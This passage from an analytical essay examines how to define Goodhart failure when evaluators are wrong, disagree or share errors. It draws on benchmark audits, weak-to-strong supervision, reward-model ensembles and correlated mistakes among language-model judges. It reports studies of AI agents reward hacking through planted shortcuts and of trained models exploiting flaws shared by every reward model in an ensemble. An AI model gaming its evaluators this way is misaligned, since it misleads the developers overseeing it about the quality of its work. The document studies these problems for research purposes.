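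One popular repair is too permissive. It has A adopt the opinion that the expert would have after learning what the expert's own opinion was. For example, an "anti-expert" might always give the true possibility a probability of only 20 per cent. Anyone who learned the anti-expert's opinion, including the anti-expert, could work out which possibility was true. A would therefore satisfy the repaired rule and count as deferring to somebody who always favours the wrong answer.

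Dorst and colleagues propose that A defers to B if A would rather have every decision made using B's opinions than A's own. Suppose A has to bet on a or b, winning 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. A expects to break even by choosing alone, but is certain to win a point if the good expert chooses and to lose one if the anti-expert does. They prove that A defers to B exactly when, for any quantity and any number t, learning that B's estimate is at least t would give A an estimate of at least t. Deferring to B is also equivalent to A expecting B's estimates to be more accurate than A's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

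Deference, like Blackwell's order, covers every possible decision, but it depends on how A thinks B's verdicts are related to the truth rather than on how they are actually related. We can therefore apply it without knowing the truth, though it still assumes that there is something for A and B to have opinions about.

It also assumes that A has opinions about B. People do, but a reward model only scores outputs, so the developer would have to decide whose verdict to trust. People can also trust the wrong evaluator. If A believes everything a charlatan says, the charlatan counts as the stronger evaluator for A.

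### The reversal objection

None of these criteria guarantees that B is right when A and B disagree. This leads to an objection to the relative definition:

1. According to the relative definition, optimisation has failed if it raises A's score and lowers B's, where B is the stronger evaluator.
2. An evaluator can count as stronger by any of these criteria and still be wrong about the outputs in question.
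3. If B is wrong about them and A is right, the outputs may have improved.
4. The relative definition would then report a failure where there was an improvement.

Someone defending the relative definition could reply that, if there is no true objective, "A is right" in the third step may mean only that a third evaluator, stronger than both, would side with A. With the third evaluator as the reference, the supposed failure would disappear. But then the improvement depends on an evaluator that perhaps nobody has consulted. It seems more natural to say that the outputs were already better and B was mistaken, especially if the question has a definite answer.

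*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, who also supplied the solutions. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The answers were numbers or could be converted into numbers, so a program could compare a model's answer with the specialist's. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

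The researchers at first thought that Astra had made several more mistakes. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each corrected solution matched Astra's answer, so those answers had been right even though they didn't match the original key. By most of the usual criteria the specialists were the stronger evaluators, since they had written the problems and in many cases had published the work behind them. They also accepted the corrections after checking the calculations, which is much better evidence than a hurried rater's agreement.

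### How often are answer keys wrong?

Such errors are common in widely used benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong, along with some of the questions. Of the 308 errors they attributed to a cause, 194 were due to the benchmark's question or solution, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the model. In one case, the automatic grader gave the model no credit for giving the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which is equal to the answer key's √6P/18.

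On one of the benchmarks, which covers condensed matter theory, the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent with the same grading method. For four of the other benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong, so they could find right answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked right.

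Audits in other fields have found similar problems:

- In medicine, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used AI agents to check 1,047 answers to medical calculations and flagged 26.6 per cent as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the agents in all seven of the cases they reviewed at that stage.
- In programming, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI has since audited that for flaws too.
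- In Arabic, *Jais 3* (2026) reports an audit of 15 benchmark sets by three frontier models. A wrong answer key was the most common reason for removing a question.

Wrong keys can also spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer benchmarks had copied wrong labels from older ones.

Some flaws don't support the objection. One physics question required calculating an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, and the two give results that differ by a factor of four. A model that used a different convention from the key was no more right than the key, because the question had no single right answer until a physicist rewrote it.

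It can also be unclear whether a label is wrong, particularly when it records a preference. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of 8,552 comparisons in a test set of human preferences between chatbot replies. One language model judged 191 of the labels to be mistakes. The count fell to 118 when at least two of three models had to agree, and to 38 when all three did. Nobody can check such labels by redoing a calculation, so the third evaluator's verdict may be the only evidence of whether they are wrong.

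These audits show that a trusted reference can be wrong, but they compare evaluators without optimising a model against either. The error could grow during training. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based programs rejected a larger share of correct answers when more capable models wrote them. If a developer used such a program as the reference, the model's score could fall even as its answers improved.

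### Weak supervisors and stronger students

Developers may face this problem more often as models overtake the people who supervise them. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training a large language model on labels from a smaller one, mistakes included. The larger model often became more accurate than its smaller supervisor. A common explanation is that it had already learned much of what the task required, and the labels mainly indicated which task to do.

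Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the large student model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Measuring all three accuracies requires an answer key. Grading the student against the supervisor's labels instead would count the student as wrong whenever it was right and the supervisor was wrong.

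*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses when a student can surpass its supervisor. It recommends that the supervisor be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that training stop before the student learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes. A student trained for too long overoptimizes in the usual sense, because its agreement with the supervisor rises while its accuracy falls.

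The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. Under those assumptions, more disagreement guarantees a larger improvement. But a developer who treated the supervisor as the stronger evaluator would count the same disagreement against the student. The developer can't tell from the two sets of verdicts alone whether the theorem's assumptions hold.

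## What if equally trusted evaluators disagree?

The relative definition compares a proxy with a single reference evaluator, but often several evaluators have an equal claim to that role, such as three physicians with the same qualifications. If one physician thinks training has improved a model's answers and another thinks it has made them worse, the definition gives two results for the same training run. How to handle this depends on why they disagree.

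### Mistakes, unclear questions and different standards

People who grade AI outputs disagree for at least three reasons. One of them may have made a careless mistake. The question may be unclear, so they are in effect answering different questions. Or they may understand the question the same way but want different things from an answer.

Machine-learning researchers have often treated all disagreement between labelers as error and kept the majority's choice as the "gold" label. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued that this makes sense when labelers are asked whether a picture contains a bird, but often not when they are asked whether a comment is toxic. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, as distinct from slips of attention. On this view, the word "disagreement" is misleading because it implies that the labels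 can't all be right.

Asking the same people again can reveal mistakes. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time. But even a careful person may answer a borderline case differently the second time. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a better test. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. Two months later, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), they judged everyone's labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. Someone who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably made a mistake. If people accept each other's explanations for different labels, the sentences probably have more than one reasonable reading.

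*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a task can be unclear. A task is ambiguous if it doesn't give enough information to settle on one interpretation, and vague if it doesn't say where to draw the line. Suppose raters have to decide whether a message is rude. The task is ambiguous if they can't tell whether the sender and recipient are close friends. It is vague if they know everything about the conversation but nobody has said how blunt a message must be to count as rude.

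Whether to resolve a disagreement or record it depends on the criterion. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives two examples involving medical notes written by AI. A note either preserves an instruction to seek emergency care or it doesn't, so if clinicians disagree about that, one of them is wrong. But they may have good reasons to disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and in that case the disagreement is worth recording.

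### How often do experts disagree?

Experts rarely disagree when the criteria require little judgement. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, people checked details such as calculated values and required fields, and their verdicts matched 99.8 per cent of the time. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared whole pieces of work from their own occupations. They agreed only 71 per cent of the time, although they spent over an hour on the average comparison.

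Evaluators also often disagree in the preference comparisons that developers use to train reward models. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found substantial disagreement about which of two answers was better in 39 per cent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in another. They then examined samples of these pairs for causes, allowing more than one cause per pair. Answer length played a part in 38 and 44 per cent of the disagreements, and an unclear request in 20 and 22 per cent. Errors in the AI's answers, which some evaluators may have missed or thought unimportant, played a part in 14 and 24 per cent.

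The largest body of evidence on experts comes from HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether an answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Little of this came from some physicians being stricter than others, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. The criterion accounted for 15.8 per cent, and the remaining 81.8 per cent was specific to the case.

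In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4 per cent when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2 per cent when there was no uncertainty. So physicians can agree about whether an answer deals well with an unsettled medical question, but find agreement harder when they don't know enough about the patient. Better questions would probably remove some disagreement, but not most of it, since these categories explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but none graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much.

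Differences in standards are clearest in a study of psychiatrists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales. Even after practising together for 90 minutes, they gave ratings in which only about 27 per cent of the variation reflected differences between the replies. Replies to messages about suicide were among the most disputed, and replies about attention deficit disorder were the least.

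One scale measured how clearly a reply stated the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2, including 96 per cent of those a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a good reply had to state outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

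Neither psychiatrist was careless. If the instructions had stated whether an explicit reminder was necessary, the two would probably have given similar scores. But they would still have disagreed about whether a good reply needs one, so the dispute would have moved from scoring the replies to writing the instructions.

A constant difference in strictness doesn't matter much for Goodhart failure, because both psychiatrists will still report the same rise or fall. They can disagree about whether the model improved when training changes something they value differently. Suppose training makes a model's replies warmer but removes reminders that they come from an AI. The lenient psychiatrist might see an improvement and the strict one a decline, and both could be applying their standards correctly.

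### Agreement without an answer key

Researchers who have no answer key often report how well their judges agree. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that could raise the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether each of 1,258 runs involved reward hacking. They agreed on 93.6 per cent of the runs. Their Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, was 0.872, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

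The two measures can give different impressions. In one of the three tasks, the correct labels were coin flips, so no honest method could be expected to get more than half of them right. The judges agreed on 86.4 per cent of these runs, but kappa was only 0.52. Claude found reward hacking in 11.7 per cent of them and GPT-5.4 in 21.0 per cent. Two judges giving random verdicts at those rates would agree about 72 per cent of the time, because both would usually find no hacking. Kappa is only 0.52 because 86.4 per cent is about halfway between 72 per cent and perfect agreement.

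Prasad and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the judges' different thresholds for noise, meaning how good a score had to be before they stopped putting it down to luck. This is vagueness in Guerdan and colleagues' sense. Prasad and colleagues knew how far each agent's score dropped on the hidden test, and they called this gap a ground-truth signal. But the judges saw those scores too, and still had to decide how large a gap counted as reward hacking, because there is no answer key for that question.

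Model judges that often agree may still be making the same mistake. The researchers also had people label 31 runs, mostly difficult ones. In the 23 usable cases where the two judges agreed with each other, the human label matched theirs in 18. Because the sample was deliberately difficult, this is weak evidence of the judges' overall accuracy. The comparison also doesn't show whether the human label or the judges were right in the other five cases.

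### Making one standard out of many

Suppose three equally trusted reference evaluators score a model before and after training. The first one's average score rises by 0.3, the second's rises by 0.1 and the third's falls by 0.2. The mean change is about +0.07, so the model seems to have improved. Now suppose the third evaluator had reported the same judgments on a scale with three times as many points. Its score would have fallen by 0.6, and the mean change would be about −0.07. The model would then seem to have got worse, even though only the third evaluator's scale is different.

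| Rule | Verdict | Verdict with the third scale tripled | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Improvement | Decline | Depends on the scales |
| Majority | Improvement | Improvement | Ignores the size of changes |
| Unanimity | None | None | Often gives no verdict |
| Keep every score | Two rises, one fall | Two rises, one fall | Leaves the decision to someone else |

Dividing each evaluator's scores by their standard deviation would undo the tripling, but it assumes that a difference of one standard deviation matters equally to every evaluator. A psychiatrist who gives nearly every reply a 2 has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it would magnify the few exceptions. Averaging can also produce a score that no evaluator would give. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 because it recommends professional help, and another gives it a 2 because it doesn't mention that it comes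 from an AI, the average is 3, which neither thinks the reply deserves.

A majority vote avoids the problem of scales but can contradict itself, as the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in the eighteenth century. Suppose three judges compare an early, a middle and a late version of a model:

- Judge 1 prefers early to middle, and middle to late.
- Judge 2 prefers middle to late, and late to early.
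- Judge 3 prefers late to early, and early to middle.

Two of the three evaluators prefer the early version of the model to the middle one, and two prefer the middle version to the late one, so a majority thinks each stage of training made the model worse. But two also prefer the late version to the early one, so a majority thinks the training as a whole made it better.

Majority labels also hide disagreement from a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one on majority labels to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when people had agreed about which was better, and 1.22 when they had disagreed. Training a language model on such scores pushes it toward a disputed style nearly as strongly as toward one that everyone likes.

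Requiring unanimity protects evaluators in the minority. Mahmoud and colleagues did this by counting a credit as exploitation only if the whole panel rejected it. Some developers instead discard every example on which people disagree, but Plank notes that this wastes data and can produce worse models.

Keeping every score loses the least information, though someone still has to decide whether, say, a fall in approval from 90 to 70 per cent of raters counts as failure. Even a full record can be misleading if raters had to choose a single option. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied "rating indeterminacy", where a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. Suppose 100 people have to say whether a comment is toxic, and they split evenly. Half may be sure that it is and half sure that it isn't, or all 100 may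 think either answer is reasonable and pick one at random. Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices can't distinguish such possibilities unless the instructions tell raters what to do when more than one answer seems right.

This can affect which language model a developer chooses as a judge. In one test on toxic comments, the usual agreement measure ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of eight models and Mistral Small seventh. When the researchers allowed for comments with more than one reasonable rating, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with the human ones. The researchers had no data on which ratings people would have found reasonable, so they simulated them under a range of assumptions. The result therefore shows how far the usual method can go wrong, but not how often it does. The researchers recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe"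 option or letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

### Allowing an undecided verdict

Guerdan and colleagues' 2024 framework reports a range for a model's performance when some questions have several correct answers. Goodhart failure can have a similar definition. Instead of a single reference evaluator, take a set of admissible ones, meaning all those with a reasonable claim to the role. Suppose that optimising against a proxy has raised the proxy's score between an earlier and a later version of a model. Then:

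- failure is definite if every admissible reference gives the later version a lower average score
- failure is absent if none of them does
- otherwise, it is indeterminate whether there was a failure.

The verdict in the example with three references is indeterminate, with or without the tripled scale. If the set has only one member, this is the strong form of the relative definition.

The idea resembles supervaluation, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in the 1970s. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but we could reasonably make it precise, for example by setting the minimum height for a man anywhere from 180 to 190 centimetres. According to the theory, "he is tall" is true if it is true wherever we put the boundary, false if it is false wherever we put it, and otherwise neither. A man of 200 centimetres is tall, a man of 165 is not, and for a man of 185 the sentence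 is neither true nor false. In the definition of Goodhart failure, each admissible reference is one way of making "worse" precise.

The theory also explains how some comparisons can be definite when others are not. Wherever we put the boundary, if a man of 185 centimetres is tall, so is a man of 186. Similarly, suppose three references score a model as optimisation increases, and their scores peak at 4, 9 and 16 nats from the starting point. Further optimisation definitely improves the model up to 4 nats and definitely makes it worse beyond 16. In between, the references disagree about whether it helps. A cautious developer would stop at 4, which is close to Steiner's advice to stay where all reasonable models of a person's values agree.

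Critics of supervaluation object that it makes it true that there is an exact minimum height for being tall, because every way of making "tall" precise sets one, even though no particular height can truly be called the minimum. The corresponding claim about training, that there is a best stopping point, is less strange because it means only that every reference has one, though not the same one.

The comparison with vagueness works when disagreement comes from unclear questions or different standards, but not when it comes from mistakes. A grader who misread an answer isn't offering another reasonable way to draw the line. Researchers need to find and correct such errors first, because leaving them in would needlessly make many verdicts indeterminate.

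### Who counts as admissible?

The main drawback of this definition is that it will leave many cases undecided. Adding a reference can turn a definite verdict into an indeterminate one, but never the reverse. If each reference independently had an 80 per cent chance of showing a decline, three references would all show it 51 per cent of the time, and ten only 11 per cent of the time. Real evaluators tend to agree more than independent ones would, so they would usually leave fewer cases undecided. Chance variation adds to the problem, because a tiny rise in one evaluator's average score can prevent a verdict of failure. Researchers would have to disregard changes smaller than the margin of error.

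Any single reference can therefore block a finding of failure. The set can't include the proxy, because the proxy's score has risen by assumption and failure could then never be definite. It can't include a close copy of the proxy either. A developer who wanted to avoid bad news could look for one lenient evaluator and insist that it was admissible. A hostile critic could add an evaluator that scores every change as worse, so that no training run would ever be cleared.

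It would be circular to exclude an evaluator because of its verdict on the training run in question, but some tests of admissibility don't depend on the disputed outputs. An evaluator should have the relevant information, give much the same verdict when asked twice, and get clear cases right. Anyone who admired the overoptimized summary about the "28yo dude" would fail the last test. Choosing the clear cases takes judgment, but people who disagree about borderline answers can often agree on which answers are terrible.

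These tests can exclude careless and uninformed evaluators, but not a competent one with unusual standards. The strict psychiatrist was consistent, qualified and able to explain the standard. Someone could argue that this standard is wrong for a particular service, perhaps because its users already know they are talking to an AI. That argument is about what the service is for, and the people who run the service may not be the only ones entitled to decide that.

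Requiring agreement from nine in ten references, instead of all of them, would decide more cases and prevent a single reference from blocking a verdict. It would also overrule some evaluators whom everyone had accepted as reasonable. A developer could instead keep the strict definition and decide separately what to do when the verdict is indeterminate. For replies to people at risk of suicide, it might be sensible to withhold a new model if even one admissible reference found it worse. For the style of a poem, the developer could let users choose.

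## Do weaker and stronger evaluators make the same mistakes?

When two evaluators disagree, a developer knows to investigate, but if the proxy evaluator and the reference evaluator make the same mistake, their scores agree and nothing seems wrong. This is a serious problem for the relative definition, because under it Goodhart failure can be detected only by comparing the two scores. Someone who defines the failure by the true objective can still say that both evaluators are wrong, even if nobody has noticed the mistake.

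### How much the comparison can miss

Let V be the value of an answer, meaning how good it really is. Both scores reflect V, but both also contain a shared error C, such as extra credit for length. Each evaluator has a separate error as well, e for the proxy and f for the reference:

proxy score = V + C + e

reference score = V + C + f

Suppose all four quantities are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 for V, 0.5 for C and 0.5 for e. The proxy score then has a variance of 2.

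Now someone selects answers with a proxy score of p. On average, each component contributes to p in proportion to its share of the variance, so the expected value is

E(V | p) = p × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(C) + Var(e))

This is regression toward the mean, the mechanism behind regressional Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the same formula for a proxy that equals the gold score plus noise, but does not include an error shared by the proxy and the gold score.

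If p is 4, V contributes 2 on average, and C and e contribute 1 each. The reference score includes V and C but not e, and f averages zero because nobody selected for it, so the expected reference score is 3. The proxy score is therefore 2 points above the answers' expected value but only 1 point above the expected reference score, so the comparison reveals half of the proxy's overestimate. In general, it reveals the fraction Var(e) / (Var(C) + Var(e)), which is zero if the reference shares all of the proxy's errors.

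In this example the value still rises with the proxy score, but less than it seems to. A shared error can also hide a decline in value. If training pads the answers so that C rises by 3 and V falls by 1, both scores rise by 2 even though the answers have got worse, so neither the strong nor the weak form of Goodhart failure appears.

The size of f doesn't affect these averages, so a stronger evaluator can give a less accurate average than a weaker one. Suppose one reference shares C with the proxy but has little other error (f has a variance of 0.1). Its scores correlate with the value at 0.79. Another reference doesn't share C but is very noisy, with an error variance of 3, and its scores correlate with the value at 0.5. The first is the stronger evaluator by accuracy, but it gives the selected answers an average of 3, while the noisy one gives them the correct average of 2. With 1,000 answers,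 the standard error of the noisy average would be about 0.06. A developer looking for Goodhart failure may therefore learn more from an evaluator that is worse at judging single answers, if its errors are unrelated to the proxy's.

### The value was an assumption

This argument assumed V, which neither evaluator outputs, and C is an error only relative to V. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone can't separate V from C. If we add any quantity that averages zero to the value of each answer and subtract it from every evaluator's error, all the scores stay the same, so they fit the new split between value and error as well as the old one. For example, if we defined the value as V + C, there would be no shared error, and the reference average of 3 would be exactly right.

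Someone defending the relative definition might welcome this result. If no score could distinguish V from V + C, a definition loses nothing by leaving the difference out. People who talk about a shared error usually have in mind another evaluator that doesn't share it, such as a reader who finds the long answers padded. On this view, V in the example stands for the average verdict of a third evaluator whose errors are unrelated to those of the other two. The missing half of the shortfall is the extra divergence that would appear if somebody used that evaluator as the reference.

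I think this reply works when a third evaluator is available, but it has trouble with timing.

If two models both miss a fault in a program and the program crashes a year later, most people would say the fault was there all along and the earlier comparison gave the wrong result. A defender of the definition can answer that a check someone might run later already counts. But then the definition depends on evaluators nobody has consulted, as it did in the reply to the reversal objection, and someone has to decide which possible evaluators to include.

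### Ensembles of reward models

One way to reduce error is to optimise against several reward models at once. In 2023, two groups tested how far this prevents overoptimization.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The researchers trained five small proxies on the same gold labels, changing only the random seed, which affects a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In some runs they also reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human inconsistency.

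In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score or the penalty practically eliminated overoptimization. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the penalty reduced overoptimization, but stopped it only when combined with a small, separate penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a separate penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

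These results concern errors relative to the gold model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data for two of its three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models per task, giving 25 per size. On ordinary test data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. When the researchers optimised against one, the others disagreed with it much more, especially those built from a different language model.

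In a summarisation test, answers selected with a single reward model beat the starting model's answers 85.3 per cent of the time on average. This rose to 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members were all built from one original model, and to 90 per cent when the members were built from five. Greater variety among the members helped, but some failures remained because every member gave them high scores. When the researchers trained an assistant with reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. In a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

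The worked example shows why averaging can give false reassurance. If a developer averages five proxies with the same shared error and independent separate errors, the variance of the separate part falls from 0.5 to 0.1. An answer with an average score of 4 now has an expected value of 2.5 and an expected reference score of 3.75. The shortfall has shrunk from 2 to 1.5, but comparing the average score with the reference score shows only 0.25 of it. Adding more proxies can't remove the rest. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes a similar result for training. If an ensemble's members share a bias, a larger ensemble leads to the model that is best according to the biased average.

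Eisenstein and colleagues also found signs that their reference evaluator shared errors with the proxies. This evaluator was a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data as the proxies but more accurate on test data. When they checked the results again with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data, they found more reward hacking under reinforcement learning. They concluded that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the proxy can overestimate performance. PaLM 2 might also have judged by different standards, but we would expect this result if the larger reward model shared some of the proxies' mistakes.

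### How often do language models err together?

Many developers now use language models as evaluators, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
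|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More importantly, models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and other shared features. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

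Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the right answer and be counted as making the same mistake. This could exaggerate the link between accuracy and similarity, though Kim and colleagues also found such a link when they compared models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each option.

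Shared mistakes distort the scores that one model gives another. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones, whose right answers they sometimes marked as wrong. In a separate test with nine judges and 39 models, Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Because this bias favors other models as well as the judge's own writing, using a different model as the judge doesn't solve the problem.

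Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of similarity. If two evaluators wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each evaluator accepts 10 per cent of false claims. If their errors were independent, 1 per cent of false claims would be accepted by both. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, that share would be about 4.2 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce it to 3.3 per cent, while halving one evaluator's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 2.9 per cent.

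The correlations in this example come from the study of 15 models and five datasets. The researchers judged whether claims were true using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models' probes accepted false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore weak protection against shared mistakes, particularly if that judge is less accurate.

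### Nine judges and about two votes

Developers often hope that a panel will correct its members' mistakes. The mathematical basis for this hope is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each judge has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the judges err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. If such judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time on a panel of three and about 90 per cent on a panel of nine.

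In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say that the theorems' main metaphysical assumption is that an objectively correct alternative exists. Someone who denies that a true objective exists therefore can't use these theorems to explain why a panel is a stronger evaluator than one of its members.

Independence is the other difficulty. Suppose a wrong answer is so persuasive that each judge has only a 30 per cent chance of rejecting it. Even if the judges decide separately, a majority of nine will reject it only about 10 per cent of the time, so the panel does worse on that answer than a single judge would. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in a working paper also called *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and their competence are fundamentally in tension.

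A formula from survey statistics gives a rough measure of what correlation costs. If n judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.4 independent judges (3/2.2). Adding more judges at that correlation never raises the total above about 1.7 (1/0.6).

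*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and their answers were compared with the majority label from 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

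Even on the 319 pairs where all nine models agreed, 9.1 per cent of the verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.02 per cent. Using one model from each family did not help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentence pairs, where the human majority isn't necessarily right. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the nine models counted as only 2.67 independent judges even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people counted as about 5.8 independent judges on the full set, although those people came from the same group whose majority defined the right answer.

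An average correlation can also hide the worst cases, in which every model fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The count is small, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a universal failure. No vote among these models could have produced the key's answer to any of those 17 problems.

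### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that tries to estimate evaluators' error rates from agreement alone, originally for doctors' assessments of patients. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority verdicts, and estimates each evaluator's error rates against them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the evaluators who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

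A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three judges label answers as right or wrong, half the answers are right, and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be their accuracies. If their errors are independent, judges 1 and 2 agree with probability

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and there are similar equations for the other two pairs. If the agreement rates are 74, 66 and 62 per cent, the equations give accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 per cent. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent fit equally well, so one also has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

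Now suppose that all three judges make the same mistake on 20 per cent of the answers. On the rest, each is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time. Their true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.875, or 70 per cent, but each pair agrees 82.5 per cent of the time. Because the method infers accuracy from agreement, it estimates that each judge is right about 90 per cent of the time. More data would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

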